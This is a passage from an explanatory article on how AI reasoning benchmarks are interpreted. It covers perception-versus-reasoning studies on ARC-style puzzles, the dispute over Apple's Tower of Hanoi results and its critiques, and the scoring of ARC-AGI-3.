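| Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |

OpenAI compiled the table itself and used each model's best result at any effort setting. Both columns are for fixed puzzles, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* contrasts with the interactive environments of ARC-AGI-3. What held the earlier models back still matters, because people will be tempted to draw the same conclusion about reasoning from a low score on the next visual test.

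### Describing each picture before solving the puzzle

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, suspected that the models were failing to see the puzzles properly. Their starting point was that people also struggle when the same puzzle is shown as rows of digits, one digit per colour, although the rule hasn't changed.

The puzzles came from three sets in the style of ARC. Mini-ARC has smaller grids, fewer colours and simpler rules than the original. In Bongard-LOGO, the model sees two groups of drawings, one of which shares a concept that the other lacks, and has to say which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, it sees six scenes in which various objects do or don't light up a board. It then has to say whether other combinations of objects would light the board or leave it dark, or whether the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

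In the ordinary version of the test, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, received the whole puzzle as images and answered. In the two-stage version, a model first wrote a description of each image, and the answering model then received both the images and the descriptions.

During the first stage, the describing model saw only one image at a time, without the rest of the puzzle. From a single grid, it could report only details such as a green shape in the upper left. If it had seen a grid and its transformed partner side by side, it might have written that the green shape had turned by 90 degrees, which is most of the solution. It would then have been impossible to tell whether a higher score came from reading the images better or from reasoning done while describing them. The instructions were also the same for every puzzle in a set, so they couldn't hint at a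 particular rule.

This protection is weaker for Bongard-LOGO because the hidden concept is a property of each drawing in the group. An accurate description of one drawing may already include the word for it. The answering model still has to identify which property the whole group shares, but that is easier when the word appears repeatedly in the descriptions.

| Puzzles | Describing model | Answering model | Images only | Images and descriptions |
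|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |
| ACRE | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 82.5% |

In the first three rows, one model did both jobs and gained 11 to 13 points. In the last row, LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model, rose from 22% to 82.5% on ACRE when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the descriptions. GPT-4o scored 93% on the same puzzles from the images alone, so its descriptions closed 60.5 of the 71 points between the two models. Most of the difference was therefore in reading the scenes, although anyone comparing only 22% with 93% would have concluded that GPT-4o was far better at working out causes.

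Lucky guesses make the smaller gains harder to interpret. Bongard-LOGO offers two answers, so guessing gets about half right. The correction for guessing used earlier for multiple-choice tests turns the rise from 62% to 73% into a rise from 24% to 46%, which makes the benefit of the descriptions look larger. The gain in ACRE's third row may mean less than it appears to. If each question is scored separately, guessing among three answers would score about 33%, and LLaVA-1.5 only rose from below chance to roughly chance.

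### How the error count favours perception as the culprit

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning to find where each failed attempt went wrong. They divided a solution into four steps: reading the examples, finding the rule, reading the test image and applying the rule. When an attempt contained several errors, they classified it by the earliest one. They checked 50 puzzles per run for Mini-ARC and ACRE, and 100 for Bongard-LOGO.

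| Run | Correct | Misread examples | Wrong rule | Misread test image | Misapplied rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, images only | 6 | 38 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mini-ARC, with descriptions | 13 | 22 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Bongard-LOGO, images only | 62 | 25 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Bongard-LOGO, with descriptions | 73 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| ACRE, images only | 12 | 29 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions | 18 | 22 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
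| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions | 41 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that perception causes about 80% of failures. The three image-only runs contain 120 failures, of which 92 (77%) began with misread examples. Adding the failures that began with misread test images brings the total to 103, or 86%.

Assigning each failure to its earliest error guarantees that perception gets the blame whenever both skills fail, because reading comes before reasoning. Let $p$ be the chance that a model misreads a puzzle and $r$ the chance that it would get the rule wrong even after reading correctly. If the two are independent, the share of failures assigned to perception is

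$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,r}.$$

A model that is equally bad at perception and reasoning, with $p = r = 0.5$, fails on 75% of puzzles, and the formula assigns two-thirds of those failures to perception. If the researchers had blamed the last error instead of the first, they would have assigned two-thirds of the same model's failures to reasoning.

Counting the earliest error makes sense because a model that has misread the examples never gets a fair attempt at the rule, so its wrong rule is not evidence about its reasoning. The count is useful for deciding what to repair first, but it is a poor measure of how well the model reasons because most of the reasoning went untested.

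A better estimate comes from the puzzles where the model read the examples correctly. On Mini-ARC with images only, GPT-4o read the examples correctly in 12 puzzles and found the rule in 8 of them (67%). With descriptions, it read 28 correctly and found the rule in 19 (68%). The descriptions therefore raised its success at reading the examples from 24% to 56% but left its success at finding rules almost unchanged. These are small numbers, but they support the main claim of Wang and colleagues. They also show that GPT-4o failed to find the rule in about a third of the simplified puzzles it had read correctly, which is easy to overlook in the 80% figure.

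On Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o's failures fell from 38 to 27 with the descriptions. Failures from misread examples dropped from 25 to 10, but failures from wrong rules rose from 5 to 12. The descriptions can hardly have made GPT-4o that much worse at finding rules. More probably, it could now read some puzzles whose rules it couldn't find, and its poor reading had been hiding this. When a model has both problems with the same drawings, fixing the misreading raises the score by less than one would expect from the number of misreading errors.

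The count depends on human judgement too, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often two people would assign an attempt to the same step. They also count every correct answer as free of errors, although a model that has misread everything will still be right by chance half the time on a two-way choice.

Researchers have the same problem when they mark proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, built a program that checks models' logical proofs and records the first substantive error. It continues past small slips of notation, so a trivial mistake early on doesn't hide the rest of the argument. They found that leading models often plan a proof well but execute it badly. Similarly, supplying descriptions for a picture puzzle corrects errors in perception, so researchers can observe the reasoning that follows.

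### Could the extra text explain the gain?

Wang and colleagues argue that any improvement with a single model must come only from easier perception, because the descriptions leave the rule as hard to find as before. They add that the longer input might make the rule slightly harder to find.

This claims too much, because the two-stage version changes more than how the model reads the pictures. The instructions for the descriptions direct the model towards things that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes, which hints at the features likely to matter. The model also has more text to work from before it answers, and models of GPT-4o's generation often did better when they wrote out intermediate steps, whatever the task. A fair control would add the same guidance and a similar amount of writing to the ordinary version.

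The ACRE results include a partial control of this kind. LLaVA-1.5 received extra text in both two-stage runs, and only the source of the descriptions differed. It scored 34.5% with its own descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's. The presence of extra text can't explain that 48-point difference, but it could explain some or all of the 11 to 13 points that a model gained from its own descriptions. The evidence for a perceptual limit is therefore much stronger for LLaVA-1.5 on ACRE than for GPT-4o on Mini-ARC.

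The four ACRE configurations leave out the reverse pairing, in which LLaVA-1.5 describes the images and GPT-4o answers. A low score for that pairing would have strengthened the case that vision limits performance, but only if GPT-4o had to rely on the descriptions. In the two-stage version, GPT-4o would also have had the images and could have ignored a bad description.

### Official runs mostly give the grids as text

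Wang and colleagues state in a footnote that most leading models attempt these benchmarks as vision-language models. But Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that almost all ARC evaluations, including the ARC Prize competitions, present each grid as a table of digits from 0 to 9. A model given only digits has no image to misread, so the two-stage result doesn't explain low scores on the official test.

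It might explain them indirectly, because a model that reads a grid row by row still has to recognise that certain digits form a square or that one shape surrounds another. This is hard, as people's difficulty with rows of digits shows. But Wang and colleagues tested only images, and their results come from three related sets of puzzles and two models that were already well behind the best in December 2025.

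Beger and colleagues compared text with images using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the ARC format. Its designers meant the puzzles to be easy for people and built each one around a simple concept such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". Beger and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. With a medium allowance for reasoning and no tools, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles from text and 5.6% from images. Claude's score fell from 60.2% to 5.2%, and Gemini's from 66.0% to 4.2%. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%.

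The models often got the size of the grid wrong when they had to read it from an image. Letting them write and run Python code helped, probably because they could then use image-processing software, and o3's score on images rose to 29.2%. Without Python, more reasoning effort did not help, and o3 scored slightly better on images at low effort (6.7%) than at medium. This result also counts against the idea that extra text is enough to make a model better at picture puzzles, though o3 is a different kind of model from GPT-4o.

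### Checking the rule as well as the answer

A model can produce a correct grid without finding the rule the designers intended. Beger and colleagues therefore asked each model to state its rule in words, and sorted the rules by hand into three groups: those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples without capturing that concept, and those that didn't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Claude gave that rule, but Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. Gemini's rule happened to fit the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary labels, and the rule produced the wrong grid for the new input. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude looked for the values that appeared least often and chose the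 second smallest. This gave the correct grid, so an ordinary grader would have counted it as a success.

When the puzzles were presented as text, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the rules for about 19% of people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those grids raises the figure to 9%. People worked from pictures, so they couldn't have exploited the digits. Nobody has tested whether they would take similar shortcuts if they had the text.

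The next table compares how often the model produced a correct grid with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. All runs allowed Python. The rule figures for text combine the separate percentages that Beger and colleagues give for correct and incorrect grids.

| Model | Input | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | text | 75.6% | 57% |
| o3 | images | 29.2% | 40% |
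| Claude Sonnet 4 | text | 55.0% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | images | 6.9% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | text | 60.4% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | images | 5.8% | 24% |

o3's grid score overstates how often it found the intended idea when puzzles are given as text, but every model's grid score understates this when they are given as images. Switching from text to images lowered o3's grid score by 46 points but its rule score by only 17, so much of the loss came in reading the details and writing out the answer. Claude's rule score fell by 43 points, which suggests that it often couldn't make out enough of the picture to form the right idea. Beger and colleagues found signs of a visual error in 49% of o3's image puzzles, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. They counted any visual error that contributed to a failure, so the same attempt may also have included a reasoning error.

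When the puzzles are presented as text, o3's score for correct grids is about 21 points higher than Claude's, yet the two state the intended rule equally often. Part of the gap comes from answer formatting. Claude sometimes wrapped the rows in brackets or separated them with commas, and the grader rejected those grids. In the runs without Python, accepting such layouts raised Claude's text score from 60.2% to 72.5%, within five points of o3. Large answers seem to be another obstacle. On counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single short row, o3 scored 80% from text and people scored 61%. On puzzles that require removing stray cells and reproducing everything else, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%.

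Sorting the rules has its own weaknesses. An "intended" rule is the one the puzzle's designers had in mind, but a different rule that fits every example isn't logically wrong. When four of the researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on about 85% on average. When models attempted 48 of the puzzles three times each, a model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases. A model's stated rule also may not be the one that produced its grid, although the two matched in more than 90% of the attempts that the researchers could check.

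### Swapping the digits for symbols

Because some of the shortcuts relied on the digits, Beger and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with each digit replaced by a symbol. For example, 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark. The puzzles were otherwise identical. Averaged over two runs, the score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

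They interpret this as overfitting, meaning that training on ARC puzzles had made the model better at the usual digits than at the underlying task. If so, the official score overstates how well it would handle an unfamiliar version. They call the experiment preliminary, and the drop may instead be a perceptual failure in text. GPT-5.2 may have found the symbols harder to read because tables of punctuation marks are rare in the text that models learn from, while tables of digits are common. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 stands for red instead of green, would help to separate the two explanations, because it would remove the familiar colour codes but leave the grids looking as ordinary as before.

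## The Tower of Hanoi dispute: did reasoning fail, or did the test?

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reported that leading models solved small versions of puzzles but almost none past a certain size. The puzzles were given as short rules in plain text, so the models could not have failed by misreading a picture. The paper interpreted the failures as a limit on the models' reasoning. The Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered the paper, and within days critics replied that the test itself had produced the limit.

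### Four puzzles and a collapse

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. To shift $N$ disks, one moves the top $N-1$ out of the way, then the largest disk, then the $N-1$ back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore has $M_N = 2M_{N-1} + 1$ moves, which works out as

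$$M_N = 2^N - 1.$$

Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rebuilds stacks of lettered blocks in a new order. The researchers could enlarge each puzzle without changing its rules. A simulator checked every move, and the whole attempt failed if any move was illegal.

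Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

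On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero on larger ones. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point they also began to write shorter reasoning, although most of their token allowance was unused. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a fundamental limit on how much extra thinking could help such models. They have since revised the paper and added an appendix that responds to their critics.

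### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment for which he credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, counts about 10 tokens per move. The list of moves for $N$ disks then needs roughly

$$T(N) \approx 10\,(2^N - 1)$$

tokens. That is 2,550 tokens for 8 disks and 40,950 for 12. The first list to exceed the limit is the one for 13 disks, at 81,910. The model's working has to fit in the same allowance, but at 8 disks there was room to write out the full solution 25 times. The token limit can't explain a collapse at 8 disks. It did make the largest puzzles impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues have removed everything above 12 disks from the revised paper.

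Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. His first version had said otherwise. The instructions told models to include complete lists of moves in their working, and he assumed that this meant writing the list out again at every step. The total would then grow with the square of the number of moves:

$$10\,(1 + 2 + \dots + M) = 5M(M+1).$$

For 7 disks the calculation gives 81,280 tokens, so the models would have hit the limit just where they began to fail. The match was a coincidence, because the calculation relied on a wrong account of what the models wrote. Readers pointed out that on large puzzles the models went straight to the final list.

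### Did they stop on purpose?

In the corrected comment, Lawsen argues that models stop early by choice. He cites a replication on Twitter in which a model broke off its Hanoi solution with the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A grader that requires the full list marks this as a failure, even if the model could have continued.

He also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens, though he could not afford enough trials for firm statistics. The programs show that the models knew the method. They are weaker evidence that the models could have carried it out, because the recursive solution is a standard programming exercise and the computer running the program makes the 32,767 moves.

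The point where the lists first fail is more informative. A list that stops early may contain no wrong moves, but Shojaee and colleagues report that the first failure typically came around move 40 of 255 at 8 disks (another passage in their appendix puts it near move 50) and within about the first 100 moves at 10 disks. If those were wrong moves rather than the ends of lists, early stopping cannot account for most of the failures. Counting how many attempts broke a rule and how many only stopped early would show how much Lawsen's explanation covers.

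In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro without requiring any long answers. They gave it the current position and asked for only the next batch of moves, then continued in a new prompt from where the last one had ended. In ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks, Gemini still failed consistently from about 8 disks. It also used fewer tokens per request on the puzzles it couldn't solve, so the prospect of a very long answer can't be the only reason models cut their working short.

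In a second version, two copies of Gemini took turns. They did worse and began to struggle at 4 disks. They kept generating tokens and mostly made legal moves, but went back and forth without reaching the goal. Since they struggled with so few disks, the set-up itself clearly added some difficulty. The stepwise prompts may have done so too, since a model that sees only a half-solved puzzle has to work out how much of the solution is already done. These experiments are therefore better at ruling out answer length as the whole explanation than at identifying what caused the failures.

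### Small slips over many moves

A model could know the method, try to finish and still fail because it occasionally slips. If every move has the same small chance $e$ of being wrong, the chance of getting through $M$ moves is

$$P = (1-e)^M.$$

Lawsen gives the same sum for tokens: at 99.99% accuracy per token, a 10,000-token answer is entirely right less than 37% of the time.

A model's score can fall steeply as disks are added even if its error rate per move stays the same. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, $M$, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves 90% of puzzles at one size will solve about 81% at the next, then 66%, 43% and 18%.

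In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops in accuracy. They argue that genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. But the formula above, which they also give for Tower of Hanoi, predicts an abrupt drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes, whatever causes them.

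The error rate per move was probably not constant in Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31-move puzzle with 5 disks. If that means it solved 95% of attempts, it got about 0.17% of moves wrong, since $0.95^{1/31} \approx 0.9983$. With 8 disks, its first error typically came at move 40, which implies a rate of about 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

| Disks | Moves | Expected success at 0.17% errors | Expected success at 2.5% errors |
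|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 46% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% | 20% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | 4% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% | 0.2% |

Neither rate fits the results. At the lower rate, two-thirds of the attempts at 8 disks should have succeeded, but Claude's accuracy had collapsed by then and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in only 18.2% of attempts. At the higher rate, more than half of the attempts at 5 disks should have failed. The figure of 40 moves comes only from failed attempts, which makes errors look more frequent than they are. The lower rate still doesn't fit after allowing for that, because attempts that failed at 8 disks would then have made their first mistake around move 119 on average, far later than 40.

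So the models made more mistakes per move on bigger puzzles. On these figures, the rate rose about fifteenfold between 5 disks and 8. This is strange, because the first 31 moves of the shortest 8-disk solution just move the top five disks to another peg. Models that almost always solved the 5-disk puzzle on its own went wrong soon after those 31 moves, while moving the same five disks a second time. Claude also sometimes got past move 100 with 10 disks yet failed before move 50 with 12. Something about the larger puzzle, perhaps longer and more muddled working beforehand, seems to have made easy moves less reliable.

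Shojaee and colleagues reply to one version of the slip argument. A model normally chooses each token with some randomness, and over hundreds of moves an unlucky choice becomes likely. They reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, so that it always chose the most probable token. It did slightly worse, failing completely at 8 disks instead of 9, so random choice was not the cause. But a model can also slip without randomness if its most probable token is sometimes wrong.

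Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that the slips are connected. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 about 200,000 prompts for eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, and found that independent errors at a constant rate fitted the results badly. In their account, the model's attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant earlier tokens, is always slightly off. These small inaccuracies add up over a long text until they tip the model into a wrong token. Accuracy $a$ then depends on the length of the task, $c$, and on two fitted numbers: $r$, a rate of noise, and $q$, roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With $q = 2$ their formula simplifies to

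$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

This curve stays close to 100% and then drops. If a model solves half the puzzles at 7 disks, the formula gives nearly 100% at 5 disks, 16% at 8 and 4% at 9, while a constant error rate would give 84%, 25% and 6%. The first set looks more like Apple's results, but it is only an illustration, because it is easy to choose a curve that fits so few numbers. The formula predicts whether a whole answer is right, but doesn't explain why the first mistake comes so early. Outside these puzzles, it fitted most tasks well and failed completely on one. Even so, it shows how a model could go from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy without any change in how it works.

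A model's own past errors may also make new ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models without a thinking mode did better when the researchers deleted the earlier history. This affects a score that depends on the first wrong move only if the earlier errors were in the model's working.

The same study measured how many items a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These limits differ 18-fold among models available in the same year, so a collapse at 8 disks in three or four models is weak evidence about reasoning models as a class.

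### River crossings that nobody can make

Whether a River Crossing puzzle has a solution depends on the number of pairs, $N$, and the number of people the boat holds, $k$. With a boat for four or more, any number of pairs can cross. With a boat for two or three, they can cross only if

$$N \le 2k - 1.$$

In their river-crossing puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more. Puzzles with six or more pairs cannot be solved with a three-person boat, so even a perfect reasoner would have scored zero on them. Lawsen pointed this out, and the revised paper includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, explaining that larger groups need a four-person boat, which changes the nature of the puzzle. Lawsen also says that models lost marks for correctly recognising impossible puzzles, but he gives no example of a model recognising one.

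Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models they tested had mostly failed long before six pairs. The models failed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves, and Claude made its first mistake at move 4. In one printed extract with only two pairs, Claude wrongly objects to a legal first move, in which the two actors cross together and leave both agents behind. It seems to have misapplied the rule at the start, so neither the length of the answer nor accumulated mistakes explain that error.

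Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test with solvable puzzles only. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution takes little planning, because two pairs can row over, one pair can row back, and the group can repeat this until everyone has crossed, after 197 trips. Nobody leaves their own agent, so the rule never prevents a move. Gemini still wrote out nearly 200 correct moves, which is further evidence that the length of the answer was not in itself the obstacle in Tower of Hanoi.

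Gemini used the most tokens and succeeded least often on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, so it handled the three-pair puzzle that defeated the models in Apple's test. The early failure that Shojaee and colleagues stress in their reply was therefore real, but not every reasoning model of 2025 shared it.

The number of pairs is a poor guide to difficulty, and so is the number of moves. Some of the models Apple tested solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that took about 100 moves but failed at river crossings that took about 10. Lawsen's explanation is that each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require the solver to search for the right sequence of moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained fewer river crossings. They also say that they use puzzle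 size to compare results only within the same type of puzzle.

Lawsen found a mismatch in Blocks World too. The prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any sequence that worked. Finding the shortest solution can be far harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the instructions could face a harder problem than the one Apple scored. The revised paper's prompt no longer contains the word "minimum".

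### Giving the model the method

If models fail because they can't find the solution, giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle should help. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by adding the recursive procedure for Tower of Hanoi to the prompt. The models failed at about the same size as before. Critics objected that the models had already learned this famous procedure, so the prompt added nothing new. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again saw no real improvement. They concluded that models struggle to execute logical steps even when the prompt supplies them.

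That conclusion goes too far for Checker Jumping. The procedure for Tower of Hanoi produces the correct moves one after another, while the one for Checker Jumping involves trying every possible move in turn and backing up when stuck. The model therefore still has to search for the solution, and its failure could come from the search as easily as from the execution.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), of EPFL and Apple, gave models a strategy that identifies a good move in any position. They tested o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and two open reasoning models without tools. A model either wrote the whole solution at once, restarted from its latest position whenever it had done as much as it could, or made one move per prompt without seeing what came before. One move per prompt generally worked best, although GPT-5.2 did better with restarts on the larger puzzles.

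In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate on each move stayed at or below 8%. Over 4,095 moves, that rate would still ruin almost any attempt, but taking a vote among several answers removes most errors of this kind. Pushkin and Abbé credit Meyerson and colleagues with a breakthrough on the puzzle, achieved by combining isolated moves with voting. Meyerson and colleagues claim a million steps with zero errors in the title of their 2025 paper. Such a result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models cannot handle the logic of more than 8 disks. It fits better with a model that can make each move but becomes unreliable as its own earlier text accumulates.

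Gemini's failure with stepwise prompts seems to suggest that its reasoning was at fault. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reused Apple's prompts with minor changes, so Gemini probably had no rule for choosing the next move from a half-solved position, and nobody used voting to correct its mistakes. Running the same model with and without the rule would show whether the lack of a rule or the lack of voting mattered.

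In Checker Jumping, a few moves were the bottleneck. The models handled most moves easily but got these wrong more than half the time, and since they kept making the same mistake, a vote selected it. Pushkin and Abbé looked at the answers and found that the main problem was copying. After choosing a move, the model had to write out the new board, and in a long row of identical letters it would leave out one R or add an extra B. The researchers suspect that numbering the checkers would help, but they have not tested this.

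They did get further by having the model predict later moves. When its answers to a step disagreed, they had it predict eight moves ahead from the current position and the previous one, then took a vote on what those predictions implied for the disputed step. With this help, GPT-5.2 solved Checker Jumping in every run with 16 checkers a side, which takes 288 moves, and in 80% of runs with 17. The models in Apple's test had collapsed at around 4 a side, or 24 moves. The newer results come from different models with a lot of outside help, so they don't measure progress in the models alone.

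### Letting a program make the moves

Shojaee and colleagues did not let models run code. In their reply, they compare this restriction to a mathematics exam that requires students to integrate by hand. The teacher knows software can produce the answer but wants to see whether the students understand. The researchers also doubt that a model that can't follow a sequence of steps could be trusted to write complex programs.

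*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) addresses that doubt with logic formulas instead of disks. A hidden formula combines many terms, each made from a few yes-or-no inputs. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and must cancel the effect of the known terms in each row to work out which three of twelve inputs make up the next term. With 255 known terms, about half of them switched on in any row, the cancelling requires evaluating about 4,000 terms. A random guess at the next term is right once in 220 times.

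| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

(Server errors ended four more of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts with code at 255 terms.)

Each trial starts from a correct list of earlier terms, so a mistake in one step can't affect the next. The models failed because a single step required a very long calculation. They understood what to calculate, because they wrote programs that did it. This result supports Lawsen's point about the 15-disk program, using far more trials and a randomly generated problem that no model is likely to have seen. It also supports part of Apple's finding, since the accuracy of much newer models still collapses when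 they have to do a long calculation in their own text.

Two small Qwen models almost always failed when they could see a working program but not run it. Koplow and colleagues let the models solve one step with code, then switched off execution for the next step but left the successful program in view. Neither model got more than 0.4% right, even with three chances to revise.

### Which explanations survive

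The token limit explains failures only from 13 disks upwards, and the boat being too small explains failures only from six pairs upwards. Neither explains why the models first collapsed at smaller sizes. A constant chance of error per move would make accuracy drop steeply enough, but it doesn't fit where the mistakes occurred. Deliberate stopping may explain some failures, but nobody has published a count of these.

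The remaining explanation for Tower of Hanoi is unreliable execution. The models had the right procedure but carried it out less accurately as the puzzle grew. It is plausible that errors in attention accumulated, or that the model's own earlier text interfered, and the experiments so far don't separate these causes. In River Crossing, Claude's trouble with the rule itself looks like a failure of reasoning on any definition, but Gemini's success with three pairs shows that not every model failed this way.

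Lawsen ends by saying that evaluations need to distinguish reasoning from typing. But describing the failure as a typing problem is too generous to a model that goes wrong at move 40 of a procedure it knows by heart. A model that can write a correct program for 15 disks still understands something about the puzzle, even if it scores zero. Shojaee and colleagues count the execution of logical steps as part of reasoning, and by that definition their models did fail at reasoning. The test could not support the conclusion, which some readers drew, that the models had no grasp of the puzzle.

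## One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Some models did better on Tower of Hanoi when each new prompt left out what they had already written. That can work when the model knows the rules from the start, but a model that has to learn a game by playing it needs to remember what it has tried. In 2026, AI developers argued over how much ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC picture puzzles, should help models remember. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games.

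### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test as a set of small games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player may have up to five keys, an undo key and the option of clicking on a cell, but nobody explains what these do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't matter. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier.

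ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, so the contents of those games pass through AI companies' servers, and it keeps another 55 for a competition. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two people finished, so the 100% doesn't describe how an average person would score.

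The score depends on the number of moves as well as the levels completed. Suppose a model takes $a_l$ actions to complete level $l$, and the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed it, is $h_l$. The level then scores

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for the level, and one that never completes it gets nothing. Restarting a level counts as an action too, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). Later levels have more weight, so a game with $n$ levels scores

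$$E = \frac{1 \cdot S_1 + 2 \cdot S_2 + \dots + n \cdot S_n}{1 + 2 + \dots + n},$$

with a cap that stops fast play on some levels from making up for missing others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

These rules produce very low scores for partial success. In a game with six levels, a model that completes only the first two, using twice as many actions as the human baseline, has finished a third of the levels but scores 0.25 × 3/21, or 3.6%. A higher score is hard to interpret on its own. A model would get about 63% if it finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline on 63% of the games and completed no levels in the rest.

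To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model has to complete each level to reach the next, so one that learned slowly at first and quickly afterwards would also lose the later levels, which carry the most weight. The paper calls the cutoff's effect on scores negligible because completing a level that slowly would earn at most 4% of its credit, but this leaves out the credit lost on later levels.

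### Scores from March to September 2026

ARC Prize has published these scores for the semi-private games:

| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | standard | 0.43% |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | standard, new prompt | 1.5% |
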